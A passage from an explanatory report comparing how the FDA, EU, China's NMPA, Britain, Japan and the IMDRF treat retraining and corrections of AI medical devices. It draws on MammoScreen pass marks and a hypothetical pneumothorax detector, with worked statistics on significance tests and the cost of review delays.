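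The table shows the pass marks for whole mammograms. The summary sets similar ones for each breast and each suspicious area.

| Version and Hologic images used as the reference | Reference AUROC (95% confidence interval) | Largest loss the interval may include | Minimum lower limit after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2D | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Version 2, 3D with 2D | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.02 | 0.84 |
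| Version 3, 3D with 2D, plus an earlier 2D mammogram | 0.93 (0.91–0.94) | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Version 3, 3D with computer-made 2D, plus an earlier examination of the same kind | 0.89 (0.84–0.93) | 0.05 | 0.84 |

The last column is probably there to show that retraining hasn't damaged results on Hologic's images, though Therapixel doesn't explain it. If so, it would guard against a collapse like the one Wu and colleagues measured after fine-tuning pneumothorax detectors for a new hospital, but it would allow a smaller decline. In the first row, the lower limit can drop from 0.87 to 0.84, so with a test set of the same size the AUROC itself could fall from 0.89 to about 0.86.

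These published pass marks apply to all the women together, so harm to a small group could go unnoticed. For each woman with cancer, the program ranks some share of the cancer-free women below her, and the AUROC is the average of these shares. Suppose 5% of the women with cancer have a rare type of tumour, and retraining lowers their average share from 0.90 to 0.60. This lowers the overall AUROC by only 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, and a rise of 0.016 in the average for the other 95% would offset it.

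Therapixel considered subgroups such as age, race, breast density and lesion type when it tested MammoScreen 4 for clearance. But of the 1,475 women in that test, only 94 were Black and 16 were Asian, and the number with cancer in each group must have been smaller.

If hospitals found that the program missed one type of cancer on Hologic's images, retraining it to detect that cancer wouldn't match either planned change. Therapixel would have to follow the ordinary rules, and would probably need to send the FDA a new submission.

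The company will email users at least two weeks before each update, and users can opt out during that time. This gives a hospital a chance to check its own settings. It would work less well for correcting a dangerous error, because every hospital that opted out would keep the error.

### The European Union

In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies certify most medical devices that use AI. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer needs its notified body's approval for changes that could affect an approved device's safety or performance. The retrained detector would almost certainly need this approval. The manufacturer must also report a safety correction to the national authorities, normally before making it, but in an emergency can make the correction first.

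The term "significant change" matters most for devices certified under the EU's older laws, which can stay on sale for a limited time, but only if the manufacturer makes no such change to their design or purpose. European guidance generally counts a changed algorithm as significant, but not an ordinary bug fix. A company that retrained an old detector could therefore lose its temporary permission and have to certify the whole device again, which would be a strong reason to leave a known error alone. To avoid this, the guidance exempts corrections that a national authority has assessed and accepted.

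The EU's AI Act adds another test. It treats AI in most devices that need a notified body's assessment as high-risk, and it requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the first assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its purpose. A correction for an unforeseen error always meets the first condition but may not meet the second. If the retrained detector is still accurate enough and its new training data are sound, the company can argue that its compliance hasn't changed. The Act also exempts changes that the maker of a continuously learning system described in advance, which resembles the American plan.

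These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The EU's 2026 Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028. They could change again before then, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device laws so that most of the Act's high-risk rules would not apply directly to medical devices. The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

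### China's test of significance

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) uses a more mechanical rule. According to Liu and Yu (2026), in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, it divides changes to AI software into two kinds. An algorithm-driven change alters the method itself, and the agency normally treats it as major, so the manufacturer has to submit it for review. A data-driven change comes from new training data and is major only if the difference in performance since the last registration is statistically significant. Otherwise the manufacturer can handle it within its own quality system.

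The retrained detector is a data-driven change, so its classification depends on a significance test. A simple test uses only the patients on whom the two versions disagree. If the change made no difference to sensitivity, each disagreement would be as likely to be a fixed error as a new one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as significant.

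The first three rows of the table show nearly the same correction tested on different numbers of patients with a pneumothorax. The last row shows a different correction.

| Patients in the test | Errors fixed | New errors | Change in sensitivity | p-value | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 3 | +6.0 points | 0.15 | Minor |
| 200 | 18 | 6 | +6.0 points | 0.02 | Major |
| 1,000 | 92 | 30 | +6.2 points | Below 0.001 | Major |
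| 1,000 | 60 | 60 | None | 1 | Minor |

The company wouldn't have to submit the correction after testing it on 100 patients, but would after testing it on 200. Companies that test more are therefore more likely to face a review. The rule has the same weakness as a policy of releasing every update that shows no significant harm.

The last row shows a separate weakness. The 60 new errors cancel out the 60 fixed ones, so even a much bigger test set would probably not make the change count as major.

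Other parts of the Chinese system may catch some of these problems. Liu and Yu report that the NMPA asks manufacturers to show how performance varies with factors such as scanner type, disease subtype, age and sex, and that the results can lead to warnings or restrictions on use. The NMPA also encourages manufacturers to have their models tested on a certified "assessment dataset". An independent laboratory runs the test and never gives the manufacturer the data, so developers can't tune a model to the test data. The test is optional, and most published review summaries don't say whether the manufacturer took it.

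China's NMPA also suggests that manufacturers balance the distribution of cases in their training data, while the test data should match real conditions. If balancing means that half the training cases have a rare disease, the model will overestimate risk, as van den Goorbergh and colleagues' rebalanced models did. Testing on realistic data should reveal this, but only if the manufacturer measures calibration.

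Liu and Yu say that China doesn't allow a model to keep learning while in use, whereas the FDA permits controlled changes. Their article is a secondary account of the Chinese rules, and its listed affiliations include a research institute of United Imaging, which makes medical devices. China's rule helps with corrections in one way, because nobody needs to have foreseen the error. A manufacturer can add data for any reason and avoid a new submission if performance stays statistically the same. But a correction that works well is the most likely to change performance significantly, and so to require a new submission.

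### Britain, Japan and an international draft

In Great Britain, a manufacturer must report safety corrections to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). If an outside body certified the device, the manufacturer must also consult that body about substantial changes. In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published joint principles for predetermined change plans, saying that manufacturers should keep the planned changes specific and within set limits.

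Japan introduced a similar scheme in 2020. A manufacturer asks the authorities to confirm a plan for future improvements, and can then notify them of each planned change instead of applying for approval again. A company selling the pneumothorax detector in Japan would have the same difficulty as in the United States if its plan didn't cover the correction.

In April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which regulators from many countries work on common principles, published a draft on managing AI devices, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. It is neither law nor official guidance, and it leaves each country to decide which changes need approval. Under this framework, a manufacturer that retrains a model to improve its performance should assess whether it needs new permission. The draft mentions change plans as one option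 where a country offers them.

The draft is more specific about how to notice an error and limit the damage. It suggests measuring performance separately for clinically relevant groups and hospitals, and deciding beforehand what would trigger an investigation, such as a significant gap between groups. The company in the example could have found its problem this way if it had treated patients with a drain as a clinically relevant group. The draft also recommends tracking how often clinicians override a device, because frequent overrides may indicate a problem even when the model seems to perform as expected.

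The draft describes introducing a new version at a few sites first. It also calls for manufacturers to track versions so that they can trace a failure and return to an earlier version. This is harder when each hospital has its own version. The draft distinguishes customisation, in which a hospital chooses among settings that the manufacturer has already tested, from localisation, in which the manufacturer retrains the model on the hospital's own data. If the company had localised its detector at 50 hospitals, it would have 50 sets of weights to correct, and the same new data could cause different side effects in each.

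The manufacturer is legally responsible for monitoring, but according to the draft, the manufacturer may depend on hospitals for much of the data. For example, the detector's manufacturer can't compare patients with and without a drain unless hospitals report which patients had one and which turned out to have a pneumothorax.

### Delay against protection

Supporters of preapproved changes argue that reviewing every update separately keeps known errors in use for longer. The FDA says plans for preapproved changes are often the least burdensome way for manufacturers to keep improving their devices. Liu and Yu, writing about regulation in general, say some developers deliberately leave out features that would trigger expensive requirements. A manufacturer could avoid a correction for the same reason.

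According to Innolitics, MammoScreen 4 took 216 days, or about seven months, to get its clearance, though this may include time the company spent answering questions. If the pneumothorax detector is used on 1,000 patients with the condition each month, and the corrected model would find 62 more of them, then a seven-month wait would mean missing about 434 patients whom the corrected model would have caught.

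A review is worth this cost only if it stops enough bad corrections. Suppose a bad correction would miss 62 more patients a month than the old version and that nobody would notice for two years, which adds up to 1,488 missed patients. If reviewers caught every bad correction, a review would prevent more harm than it caused when more than about 23% of corrections were bad:

434 / (434 + 1,488) ≈ 0.23

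The share would have to be higher if reviewers caught only some of them, and it could be lower if hospitals took four years to notice the harm. Nobody knows the real share, because public recall data don't show how often corrections fail. The harm from waiting also depends on what the manufacturer does in the meantime. If it warns hospitals, and radiologists then check patients without a drain more carefully, far fewer than 434 people may be missed.

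Haimerl, a critic of preapproved changes, doubts that technical tests chosen in advance can show that a changed model is clinically safe. A patient's safety also depends on what staff expect from the model and what they do with its results, and a test on stored records measures neither.

MammoScreen illustrates his concern. Therapixel showed that the program helps by running three studies in which radiologists read mammograms with and without it. But under the plan, the company can release an update after testing the program without radiologists. Such a test is reasonable for a new make of scanner, if the program behaves the same way on the new images. It would be weaker evidence for a correction like the detector's, which fixes errors that radiologists have learned to expect and introduces new ones in patients with a drain, whom radiologists may have stopped checking.

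A new submission wouldn't necessarily answer Haimerl's objection, because the FDA may accept technical tests there too. In a plan, a manufacturer could also promise more than technical tests, such as repeating a study with radiologists whenever an update moves errors from one group of patients to another. This would fit the IMDRF draft, which calls for manufacturers of decision-support devices to consider studies of the clinician and the model together. Such studies take time, so including them would reduce the plan's speed advantage.

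There is little evidence on whether regulation of this kind makes AI devices safer. Liu and Yu say there is little direct, quantitative evidence for the Chinese system. As indirect evidence, they note that researchers publish far more medical models than regulators approve, and suggest that review screens out unsafe ones. But many researchers never try to sell their models, so the gap is a poor measure of how many unsafe devices or corrections a regulator has stopped.
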